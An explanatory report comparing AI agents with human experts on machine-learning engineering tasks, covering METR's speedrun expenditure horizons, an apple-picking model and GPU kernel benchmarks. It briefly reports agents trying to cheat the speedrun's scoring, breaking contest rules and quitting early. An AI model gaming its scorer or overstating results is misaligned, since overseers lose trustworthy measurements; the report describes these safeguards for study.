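# Machine-learning engineering tasks on which AI agents match or beat human experts

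## What counts as matching or beating an expert

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building programs that learn from data. It includes preparing the data, writing the code that trains a model on it, and making the model more accurate, faster or cheaper to run. Since about 2024, researchers have given this work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code without step-by-step human help, and compared the results with those of human specialists. The results are mixed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to score 89% on a test of function calling (turning a plain request into a correct command for a piece of software), while Google's own finished version scores 67%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days each to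 answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' manuscripts.

Model progress does not explain the contrast, since the rejected manuscripts came from Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the GPT-5.1 Codex Max behind the function-calling result. The tasks differ, and so do the people the agents were compared with. Google's team never aimed at function calling alone, whereas the people who graded the manuscripts had spent months on the exact question the manuscripts addressed. Both results are also specific to the models tested and the time of testing. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that capability at any moment is uneven across tasks.

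### Engineer, agent and harness

METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, divides an engineer's effort into research (reading, studying the existing code, forming a hypothesis), implementation (writing the code) and experimentation (running it, tuning it, finding out why it failed). It used this division to estimate the human labour behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Two of the contest's most productive contributors told METR that most of their hours went into ideas that failed. One of their records took about 20 hours of searching for something to improve, very little coding, and then three to five hours of tuning. Another was a one-line change that took five hours, nearly all of them spent on tuning.

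An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and picks an action, such as editing a file, running a command or searching the web. Software called the harness (some researchers say "scaffold") carries out the action and returns the output, and the model picks the next action. The harness also gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. It can be a bare loop or something more elaborate, such as the one Anthropic describes for building applications, in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third evaluates it.

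A test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The choice of harness can change the result a lot. When Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max in OpenAI's own harness, the models it trained averaged 19.7% across their tests. When they ran it in an open-source harness, the average was 7.7%, barely above the 7.5% that the starting models scored before training. But Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both kinds of harness, so nobody can assume the size of the effect in advance.

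### One trial, from edit to score

In a log that Rank and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100 graphics processor (GPU) to make the base version of Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It first ran the scoring script on 20 problems, and the base model scored 0%. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a training script, with a filter to drop examples that resembled the test problems. The first training run used about 203,000 examples. It hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through, and produced no score.

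The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, processed more of them at once, and restarted training. This time training finished, but the scoring script could not load the model because a configuration file was missing. The agent downloaded the file and ran the script on 150 problems, and the model scored 28.7%. One trial consists of changing the code, running it, and reading the score. A later trial with 30,000 examples, each used twice, reached 37.3%. The whole attempt took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

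Anthropic uses "trial" to mean a whole attempt at a task, but the narrower sense is the useful one for engineering, where one attempt can contain many trials. In METR's speedrun experiment, for example, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution in a single attempt.

### The human reference

The human reference is the human result that the agent's result is compared with. The most direct one comes from an expert who is timed doing the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its timed experts generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have much less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. Beating a timed expert shows that the agent is better on a problem new to both, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent compares with an engineer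 working on code she has known for a year.

The choice of expert matters too. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 specialists for eight tasks, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and kept only the best human attempt at each task. Those attempts are harder to match than an average specialist's. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached comparable scores with less than half the GPU time, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

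A published best result reflects the effort that some team chose to put into it. Beating it improves on the published record, but how much that means depends on how hard anyone had tried. Matching it shows less, because the agent may be reproducing a known solution. For this reason, METR set aside a group of speedrun attempts that started from a November 2024 record. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named changes that human contributors made after that date.

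A company's official model can be easier to beat on a single test than the expert teams and thousands of GPU hours typically behind it suggest, because it also has to chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and behave safely. The agent that beat Google's version trained for one test. Rank and colleagues conclude that targeted training can beat broad training on a narrow measure, but that this does not show an agent could produce the general-purpose model.

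Contest medals and leaderboard records both come from open competition. MLE-Bench, which Kirgis and colleagues list among the automatically scored tests, compares agents with the human leaderboards of 75 past contests on Kaggle, a site for predictive modelling competitions. A medal there reflects a rank among the people who happened to enter, while a record is the best result so far and can be beaten later. When Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a speedrun, was preparing to publish, the human record had already overtaken its agents, and the company started another run.

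The remaining standard is a person's judgment. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. He judged roughly 70% of the ideas fit to merge, but they accounted for only about 60% of one agent's speedup and 50% of the other's. One of the changes he rejected froze part of the network once the model was very close to the target, which he considered too specific to this contest. A maintainer's acceptance shows that a person responsible for the code would keep the change, which a score can't show.

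Acceptance by anonymous reviewers is weaker evidence than it sounds. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only those accepted. Having the original study's researchers grade the paper avoids both problems, but they know that an AI wrote it and may prefer their own approach.

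### Three claims that sound alike

A report that an agent "beat humans" may mean it beat the median contestant, a specialist with eight hours, or the product of years of collective work. The speedrun's records show how much these standards differ. By METR's count, 38 people set its 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, and ten of them account for 90% of the total speedup. The median contributor is among the other 28, who together account for the remaining 10%, so beating that person would take only a very small speedup.

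METR estimates that a 1% improvement has recently taken about 16 hours of human labour. At that rate, a specialist with eight hours would gain 0.5% on average, and quite often nothing, since contributors estimate that six individual records took between 5 and 40 hours each. Claude Opus 4.8, starting from a March 2026 record, found changes worth about 1.5%, or about 24 hours of human work at the same rate, so by this estimate it clearly beats the eight-hour specialist.

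Yet the leaderboard's contributors collectively spent roughly 1,650 hours cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The agent started from the result of that work, so a new record adds a step to it and does not show that the agent could have done the rest. The labour figures are all rough, because they rest on interviews with two contributors and a language model's reading of the code, but errors of a factor of two or three would not close a gap this large. METR makes the same comparison in money with its expenditure horizon, the sum at which an agent and a human make equal progress.

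### Scores, tests and luck

A fixed score is a number, defined before work starts, used to decide which of two solutions is better. In the speedrun, the score is the time eight H100s take to bring the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) down to 3.28.

A held-out test uses data or cases that the worker never sees and that count only towards the final score. After each experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn showed their experts and models a score on one set of data. They withheld the score on a second set, which decided the result. The separation matters because anyone who keeps whichever version scores highest on visible data will sometimes pick one that only suits the quirks of that data.

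Seed noise is the chance variation in score between runs of the same code. It is named after the seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. A speedrun script may finish 0.1% sooner on one run and 0.1% later on the next.

Over many trials, this noise creates false progress. Suppose an agent tries a hundred changes that have no effect, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of the hundred will look, on average, like a gain of about 0.75%, because the largest of a hundred random draws lies about two and a half standard deviations above the mean. An agent that keeps its best score will mistakenly report that gain as real.

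The remedy is revalidation, which means testing the claimed improvement again on fresh runs. METR did more than 40 reruns of every speedrun solution with a claimed improvement, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished. In the logs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the engineers behind the strongest human attempts measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment and later rejected any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models Jaffe and Sherburn tested, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

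### Working alone or with an expert

Results for an agent working alone do not carry over to an expert using an agent. METR expects that people who choose well when to use an agent would outperform both the unaided human and the unaided agent, but it also cites an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI help than without it. So an engineer may still benefit from using an agent that performs worse than they do, and may still be useful on tasks where the agent performs better.

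Few published comparisons set AI agents working alone against humans working without AI. Prime Intellect counted around 100 human interventions in its speedrun work with two agents. Most were checks on what an agent was doing, but staff also stepped in when agents broke the rules or stuck to one method, and an early clarification of the goal mattered a lot. Human results can also involve AI. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the specialists designed their own experiments without AI help, but an AI agent wrote and ran all the code for them, as it did for the models. The speedrun leaderboard also includes at least one record that an AI produced.

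### Questions to ask of a reported win

Four questions settle most of what a claim is worth.

- Against whom? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state the field of any "expert" human participants, their performance, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. The same details are worth asking for in engineering, along with whether the reference is the best human attempt or the average one.
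- At what budget? Equal computing is not equal money. Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides the same GPU hours, but an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt $9,123, mostly in salary.
- On whose test? If the agent can change the program that scores it, the score means little. After agents tried to cheat on early versions of its speedrun task, METR let them edit only one file and put the clock and the calculation of the loss in protected ones.
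- Rerun by whom? An agent's own best score is a claim. It becomes a result when someone else has run the same code enough times to rule out luck, and, if the code is meant for use, when the person who maintains it has agreed to keep it.

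## Comparing agents and experts at equal cost

An agent can beat an expert when each has $1,000 to spend but lose to the same expert when each has $10,000. METR describes this pattern in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research-engineering tasks, where agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR notes the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating the results of published papers.

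The agents in those tests are long obsolete, but the tests revealed a problem that remains. If one side starts fast and then slows down, which side wins depends on the budget. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring the budget at which the lead switches from one side to the other, and called this budget the expenditure horizon.

### Two curves and a crossing point

An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which human experts catch up with the agent's improvement in the score. METR has in mind problems where each additional thousand dollars of skilled labour buys about as much progress as the last. The agent improves the score faster than humans at first, but each additional dollar then brings less progress, so humans eventually catch up. The agent's spending includes both model fees and the rent of the GPUs on which it tests its ideas.

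Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% they cut from a program's running time. An agent cuts 2% and finds nothing more, however much its owner spends. People reach 2% at $5,000, so the agent's horizon is $5,000, provided it reaches 2% for less. With a budget of $3,000, the agent may already have cut 2%, while people would have cut 1.2%. With a budget of $10,000, the agent would still have cut only 2%, while people would have cut 4%.

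The horizon does not show how much money the agent saves. If the agent reached its 2% for $200, the owner is $4,800 better off than with human labour, and if it needed $4,900, the owner is $100 better off. The horizon is $5,000 in both cases. METR therefore describes a second measure, the cost saving. A buyer pays for the agent only until the next dollar would buy as much progress from a person. The saving is what people would have charged to reach that point, minus what the agent cost. METR kept the horizon as its main figure because it is easier to explain and estimate.

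An agent's horizon is zero if it never leads, and it has no horizon if people never overtake it. METR writes that if people never overtook an agent anywhere in frontier AI research, that would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

### Why an agent's progress should run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the bend in the agent's curve by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, given time. An agent picks more apples per dollar but can't reach any above a certain height.

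Let L be the share of apples within the agent's reach, A and H the sums spent on agents and on humans, and a and h the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

L × e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − L) × e^(−hH)

The part before the plus sign represents the easy gains, which both agents and humans achieve, and the rest represents the harder gains, which only humans achieve.

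Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them at ten times the human rate per dollar (a = 1 and h = 0.1, with money in thousands of dollars). For $1,000, the agent picks 19% of the apples on the tree and a person picks just under 10%. At about $3,400, each picks 29%. Doubling that budget raises the person's share to about 50% but the agent's only to 30%, because the agent had already picked nearly everything it could reach.

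Running a second copy of an agent, or running the first one for twice as long, mostly repeats the search for the same easy improvements. This is why Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. If an agent matches a specialist on one small budget, it doesn't follow that ten agents could replace ten specialists.

The model also gives a rule for dividing a budget. If the agent initially makes more progress per dollar, the cheapest plan is to spend on it first and switch to people once another dollar would buy equal progress from either. In the example, the switch comes at about $1,350, well short of the $3,400 horizon. By then the agent has picked 22% of the tree. People would have charged about $2,500 for the same work, so the saving is a little under $1,200. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before,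 so the agent provides a one-off gain rather than a lasting acceleration, although a later agent with a longer reach could provide another.

An agent's horizon also depends on whether humans or agents worked on the code beforehand. Human work removes low and high apples in equal proportion, so it leaves the horizon unchanged if progress is counted as a share of what remains. Agent work removes only low apples, which shortens the horizon. In the example, $500 of earlier work by a similar agent would cut the next agent's horizon from about $3,400 to about $1,900, and $1,350 of such work would cut it to zero.

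Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model is simplified. They assume that finding one apple does not help anyone find another, and they leave out human discoveries that open up new work for agents, as well as agents that help people pick. A bigger problem for using the model is that a low apple is defined as one that an agent can pick, so nobody can know the value of L for a task until an agent has tried it. Their estimates of how far agents could get in early 2026 range from about a week of professional labour in one passage to about a month in another, and they say they read the evidence for the longer figure loosely.

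### What a 1% speedup costs in human labour

METR's July study measured horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR first needed to know how quickly human results improved with time worked, but the contest's volunteers had not recorded their hours.

METR interviewed two contributors about six records, which took them 142 hours in total. The speedups add up to 9.8%, so each 1% took a little over 14 hours on average. The rate varied widely among the six. One record took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, or about 4 hours per 1%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, or about 53 hours per 1%.

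METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and timing logs behind each record and estimate how long a single experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with interview figures, the model's total was 37% too low, since reading and failed tuning leave little trace in the finished code. One contributor reported 40 hours for a small change that the model estimated at about 7. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

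This price applies to the contest's later period, after the 19th record, when it stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR estimates that the price was about $200 per 1% before then, when contributors were mostly bringing in techniques that others had already published. METR draws the human line straight because the later price was steady, though it doubts that the line would stay straight over a wider range.

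### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR then gave six models one run each. Each run started from record 78, a March 2026 version of the code that trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 GPUs, could run experiments in parallel, and could spend a total of up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time over five days. The harness pushed the agents to keep working because they often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard.

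The agents could score their work as often as they liked and were told to confirm a promising version with eight runs. METR counted only the gains that held up in its own reruns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no such gains, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a gain of about 1%.

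Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 means that it had gained about 1.3% after spending that much, the same as people would have gained for the money. Spending the rest of its budget raised the gain only to about 1.5%. At METR's price for human work, people would have gained 4% for $10,000 and charged about $3,750 to match the agent's final 1.5%.

These are small sums for this field. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares them with METR's estimate of roughly $250,000 of human labour for the whole contest. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of work, about half of the week that Cunningham and Shetty suggested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October, at list prices. Anyone who spent that much on a single problem like this one would pass both horizons within two days, and probably sooner, because OpenAI's figure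 covers only model use and METR's also includes GPUs.

Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from a shorter training schedule that gives more of its steps to the final stage and reaches the target about 60 steps earlier. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that feeds data to the GPUs, after using its own logs to find where the time was going. The speedrun's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch, and human contributors often make this kind of change. He described the agents' changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models.

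If we count only the changes the maintainer would merge, the gains from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fall to about 0.9% and 0.5%, for which people would charge $2,250 and $1,250. Those amounts are best treated as upper limits on the two models' horizons for code that a maintainer would accept.

### How the horizons depend on the human price

METR recalculated both horizons with a lower and a higher price for human progress, using the same agent runs.

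| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. Raising the price flattens the human line, so it overtakes the agents after their curves have levelled off rather than near the start of their runs. The $14,400 figure is more than METR allowed any agent to spend. It equals the agent's final gain multiplied by the human price, so a longer run could only have raised it. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 in the top row and behind it in the others.

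The labour estimates that determine which row is most accurate are weak. METR's 95% interval for its correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so a 1% speedup could cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. That range reflects only the variation among six records by two people.

The known omissions all make human progress look cheaper than it was. METR left out the labour of people who tried but never set a record, the work behind papers that contributors borrowed from, and general thinking and discussion of ideas. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on such thinking and discussion over a year in which he set 18 records, although METR's main text describes it as several days. If his estimate is right, it would add nearly 28 hours per record, more than doubling the average of 24 hours from the interviews. METR also counted GPU costs for the agents but not for the humans,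 but this matters little because the same contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for all 18 records. The true price is more likely to lie between the middle and bottom rows than between the middle and top ones, which would make the horizons longer than METR's main figures.

### Other weaknesses of the measurement

METR considers its harness wasteful. With 32 GPUs always available, the agents ran so many experiments that these made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR nevertheless expects that a more efficient harness would not change the horizons dramatically, and its figures support this at the middle price of $2,500 per 1% improvement. At that price, people would have matched Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement for $3,750, so a more efficient harness could have raised its horizon from $3,300 to at most $3,750, unless the agent used the savings to find something new. Efficiency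 could matter a great deal where human progress is cheaper, since at $1,000 per 1% the measured horizon is $120 and the same limit is $1,500.

Four earlier records credit an AI agent alongside a human, so the starting code already included some of the easy improvements, made with agents' help, before METR's agents began. Under the apple-picking model, this shortens the horizons of METR's agents compared with starting from code that only people had worked on. The four teams did not disclose how much their agents had spent, so the size of this effect is unclear.

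METR also cannot tell whether the models were trained on the speedrun, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed this. METR's post warns in one place that such training would make a horizon misleadingly short, and in another that it would overstate what an agent can do. Overstatement seems more likely, because training on a problem should speed up the early gains. METR did check for a simpler kind of leak by asking the models about records after number 78, and none of the models showed any knowledge of those records.

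Each model had only one run. METR's error bands reflect noise in the timing of each solution, so they don't show whether a second run of Opus 4.8 would have found the same changes or better ones. The thousand-dollar difference between the two best horizons is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

The runs also don't establish that the agents had hit a ceiling. The apple-picking model predicts one, but METR says the newer models' gains were still rising by roughly equal amounts each time spending doubled. For Opus 4.8, the last doubling or so added only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas doubling the spending on people doubles their gain. Two agents therefore gain less than two humans here, even if there is no ceiling.

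### Later measurements

The newest models in METR's July figures are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though The Decoder notes that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were already out. On a separate speedrun, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows Fable 5 closing 82% of the gap to the human record, against 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Newer models probably have longer horizons on METR's task too, but Prime Intellect's speedrun does not put a price on human progress, so its results cannot be converted into dollars. In September, METR (2026) used a constrained version of its task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, as one of five pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

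METR has also widened its testing to work that is harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its capability measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. An expenditure horizon needs a score that rises in small steps, so it is of little use on a task where every attempt so far counts as a failure.

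The July study also left out people who work with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a first attempt to measure this kind of work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-times speedup. At $150 an hour, this saved about $540 of labour per person, before any difference in model fees. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so METR could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much either one helped compared with working alone.

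## Writing faster GPU kernels

Kernel work is narrower than the NanoGPT speedrun, which rewards any change that shortens a training run, including changes to the training recipe. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor. The task is to make the kernel faster while keeping its output the same within a small tolerance. Experts have already written fast kernels for the common operations, so an agent usually has a human-written kernel to beat. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS for matrix products and cuDNN for neural-network operations, and FlashAttention and FlashInfer are open-source alternatives for running language models.

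### What makes a kernel fast

A GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second and its peak rate as about 989 trillion operations per second on two-byte numbers. The H100 can therefore do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A kernel that does far fewer operations per byte spends most of its time waiting for data.

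Tiling reduces the waiting by copying a small block of data into fast memory on the chip and using it many times before fetching the next block. When a kernel multiplies two 4096-by-4096 matrices, each number in the result depends on a whole row and a whole column. Fetching that row and column again for each number would move 275 GB and take 82 ms, while the arithmetic takes only 0.14 ms. Using blocks 128 numbers wide reduces the data moved by a factor of 128.

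Fusion combines several operations in one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back. Suppose one kernel rescales 1 GB of data and a second kernel rounds it. Each reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, so the two together take at least 1.19 ms. A fused kernel reads and writes the data only once, which halves this minimum.

An engineer can also store each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the memory traffic but loses some precision. How much precision the engineer can give up depends on how closely the output must match the original.

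Han, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, sort kernels by what limits their speed: how fast the GPU does arithmetic, how much data memory can deliver at once, or how long each piece of data takes to arrive. The right optimization depends on which limit applies. Fusion, for example, does little for a kernel that already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

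### The hardware limit

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a kernel can run. Moving 1 GB at 3.35 TB per second takes about 0.30 ms. If an expert's kernel has to move that much data and runs in 0.35 ms, an agent's kernel can be at most about 1.17 times as fast.

For large matrix products, the chip's arithmetic speed sets the limit instead. Kundu and colleagues gave an agent eight hours to write the fastest kernel it could for multiplying 4096-by-4096 matrices on an H100. Its kernel reached 766 trillion operations per second, 3.2% more than cuBLAS in the same test. A perfect kernel would be only 1.29 times as fast as the agent's. They describe the test as deliberately favourable to the agent, which worked on a single matrix size and followed a detailed human-written guide to optimizing for the H100.

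*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central step of Muon, a method for training neural networks. The original code changes a large rectangular matrix five times successively. A more efficient version combines the changes on a smaller square matrix and applies them to the large one only twice. Some of the agents' kernels took less time than the minimum calculated from the original code, because that minimum applies only to the original method and the kernels did less work.

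SOL-ExecBench, which has a public NVIDIA leaderboard, builds the limit into its score. If b is the baseline's time, m the calculated minimum and t the new kernel's time, the score for one workload is

(b − m) / (t + b − 2m)

The baseline scores 0.5, and a kernel at the limit scores 1. With a baseline of 0.35 ms and a limit of 0.30 ms, a kernel that takes 0.32 ms scores 0.71.

One of the benchmark's tasks covers 16 input sizes on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100. Kundu and colleagues report that a single agent got stuck at 0.44 on this task, while a group of agents that shared its findings reached 0.55. The group's kernels also ranked first on every task that Kundu and colleagues selected as representative, according to a copy of the leaderboard from 20 August 2026. Ranking first means that a kernel was faster than the other entries, so how it compares with an expert's best effort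 depends on who else entered.

### Correct output first, then time

A kernel's speed matters only if its output is correct, so a test checks the output before it counts the speed. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) does this with workloads from real language-model services. It can also insert the fastest correct kernels into the software that runs such services.

The organisers of a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference used this benchmark on B200 GPUs. According to *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), they divided the time of FlashInfer's kernel by the submitted kernel's time for each workload and averaged these ratios. A kernel that gave a wrong output on even one workload scored zero.

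Li and colleagues check the numbers a kernel returns and any stored data it should update, and they run it again on new inputs. They then time repeated calls in batches that last at least a second, because a single call may take only a few microseconds.

### From reference code to finished kernel

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents wrote three of the contest's kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. Nobody on the team wrote, edited or reviewed the CUDA code.

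One of the three is the top-k indexer from a DeepSeek language model. It scores every stored token (a word or part of a word) against the current query and returns the positions of the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The agents started from a plain version written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They also had 128 test workloads, a command to run the benchmark, and notes on CUDA and on NVIDIA's profiler, which records where a program spends its time.

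All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A planner read the current best kernel, its profile and the record of earlier attempts, then proposed what to try next. Several coders wrote and tested new versions in parallel. They could change only the kernel, and a version that failed any correctness check did not count. Another agent merged the best changes into a new kernel, and the cycle began again. When the coders kept failing, a further agent searched the web for ideas.

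In 69 of the 128 workloads, no sequence is longer than 2,048 tokens, so every token belongs in the answer and the kernel can skip the scoring. On these workloads, the final kernel is 477 to 5,366 times as fast as the PyTorch version, which still does all the scoring. The other 59 workloads do need scoring. On these, groups of threads were waiting for the same part of the on-chip memory, and widening one table from 32 columns to 33 removed much of the waiting. The final kernel is 107 to 756 times as fast as the PyTorch version on these 59.

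The indexer ended up running 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version on a B200, after the agents had used 414 million tokens. People still had to steer the agents, which tended to keep making small adjustments after progress had stopped, drop good changes because of unrelated bugs, and miss useful references. When this happened, the team pushed them towards bolder changes or gave them the references. Luo and colleagues think that limited knowledge of the field can be enough to steer the agents.

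### Speedups over PyTorch and over experts

The PyTorch version exists mainly to define the right answer, so a speedup of 1,101 times over it is weak evidence of how agents compare with experts. FlashInfer's indexer was 52 times as fast as PyTorch in the same test, which makes the agents' kernel about 21 times as fast as the expert one. By the same calculation, the team's sparse-attention kernel, which reads only the tokens that the indexer selected, was about 18 times as fast as the expert version. Its mixture-of-experts kernel, which sends each token through a few of a model's many sub-networks, was about twice as fast as the expert version.

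Shui and colleagues at Baidu built all five contest kernels in two ways, once with people guiding the agents and once with the agents searching alone. Two of the five kernels belong to the gated delta net, a layer that keeps a running memory of the text. One processes the prompt and the other produces new tokens. The team measured all the speedups itself on B200 GPUs.

| Kernel | Guided agents against PyTorch | Guided agents against FlashInfer | Agents alone against FlashInfer |
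|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 217× | 29.7× | 14.5× |
| Top-k indexer | 494× | 18.1× | 3.8× |
| Gated delta net, prompt | 21,078× | 13.7× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 64× | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated delta net, new tokens | 7,970× | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The kernel in the table's bottom row is nearly 8,000 times as fast as PyTorch but only 12% faster than FlashInfer's expert version, which is itself about 7,100 times as fast as PyTorch. The mixture-of-experts kernel has by far the smallest speedup over PyTorch in the table, but its speedup over FlashInfer is larger than the bottom-row kernel's.

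Some of FlashInfer's kernels are also easier to beat than others. Two teams working separately wrote indexer kernels about 18 and 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's, which suggests that FlashInfer's was far from optimal on the contest's workloads. A large speedup over it is weaker evidence of expert-level skill than a 12% speedup over a kernel that was already close to optimal.

Only one of the figures from these two teams comes from the contest's organisers, who Luo and colleagues report measured their mixture-of-experts kernel at 1.71 times FlashInfer's speed. The best entry in the track for agents with human help scored 1.68. Luo and colleagues received their result by email and are not listed among the prizewinners because of eligibility rules related to US export controls. Their own measurements had put the same kernel at about 2 times FlashInfer's speed. Different ways of averaging may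 explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to treat the self-measured speedups with some caution.

### Against the strongest expert kernels

Attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, is a harder test because experts have had to write a new implementation for each new generation of NVIDIA GPUs. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote one attention kernel for the H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100, and another for the B200. The paper compares these kernels with FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, the expert-written versions for those two generations. The researchers measured all the speedups themselves.

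The agent's H200 kernel averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 over 182 test cases, and its B200 kernel averaged 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 over 124. Against the fastest alternative in each case, including NVIDIA's cuDNN, the averages fell to 1.10 and 1.07, and the B200 kernel was at least as fast in only 63 of the 124 cases. Some of its larger wins also came from very short calls, where the time needed to start a kernel makes up much of the running time.

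These kernels match or exceed the experts' on average, but cuDNN could easily be faster for a particular workload. On the few B200 test cases taken from production models, the agent's kernel was only 2% faster than the best alternative. A person also guided the agent with 162 messages over about seven weeks, but wrote no kernel code. Oliaro and colleagues say expert teams need months to write such kernels, but they did not time an expert on the same task, so their result does not give an expenditure horizon.

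For *D2K-Bench*, Li and colleagues chose 26 kernels where experts had found a better algorithm or a better way to move data, and asked five models to write versions for the B200. Each model worked once from the task description alone and once with written advice on the expert's design, but without the expert's code. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the expert's, so 100% means equal speed.

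| Model | Without design advice | With design advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

Of the five models, only GPT-6-Astra beats the experts without advice. The other four fall well short when they work alone, and Opus 4.8 catches up only when someone explains the design. Testing only those four would have led to the wrong conclusion about what agents can do. GPT-6-Astra's margin probably overstates its advantage a little, because the agents knew which input sizes would count, about three per task, whereas experts usually write library kernels for many more.

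The advice had three levels: the algorithm, the movement of data, and low-level GPU techniques. Most of GPT-6-Astra's improvement came from the advice on the algorithm. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the advice on GPU techniques than from the advice on moving data, which suggests that they still had trouble making a known design run fast.

### Agents alone and agents with people

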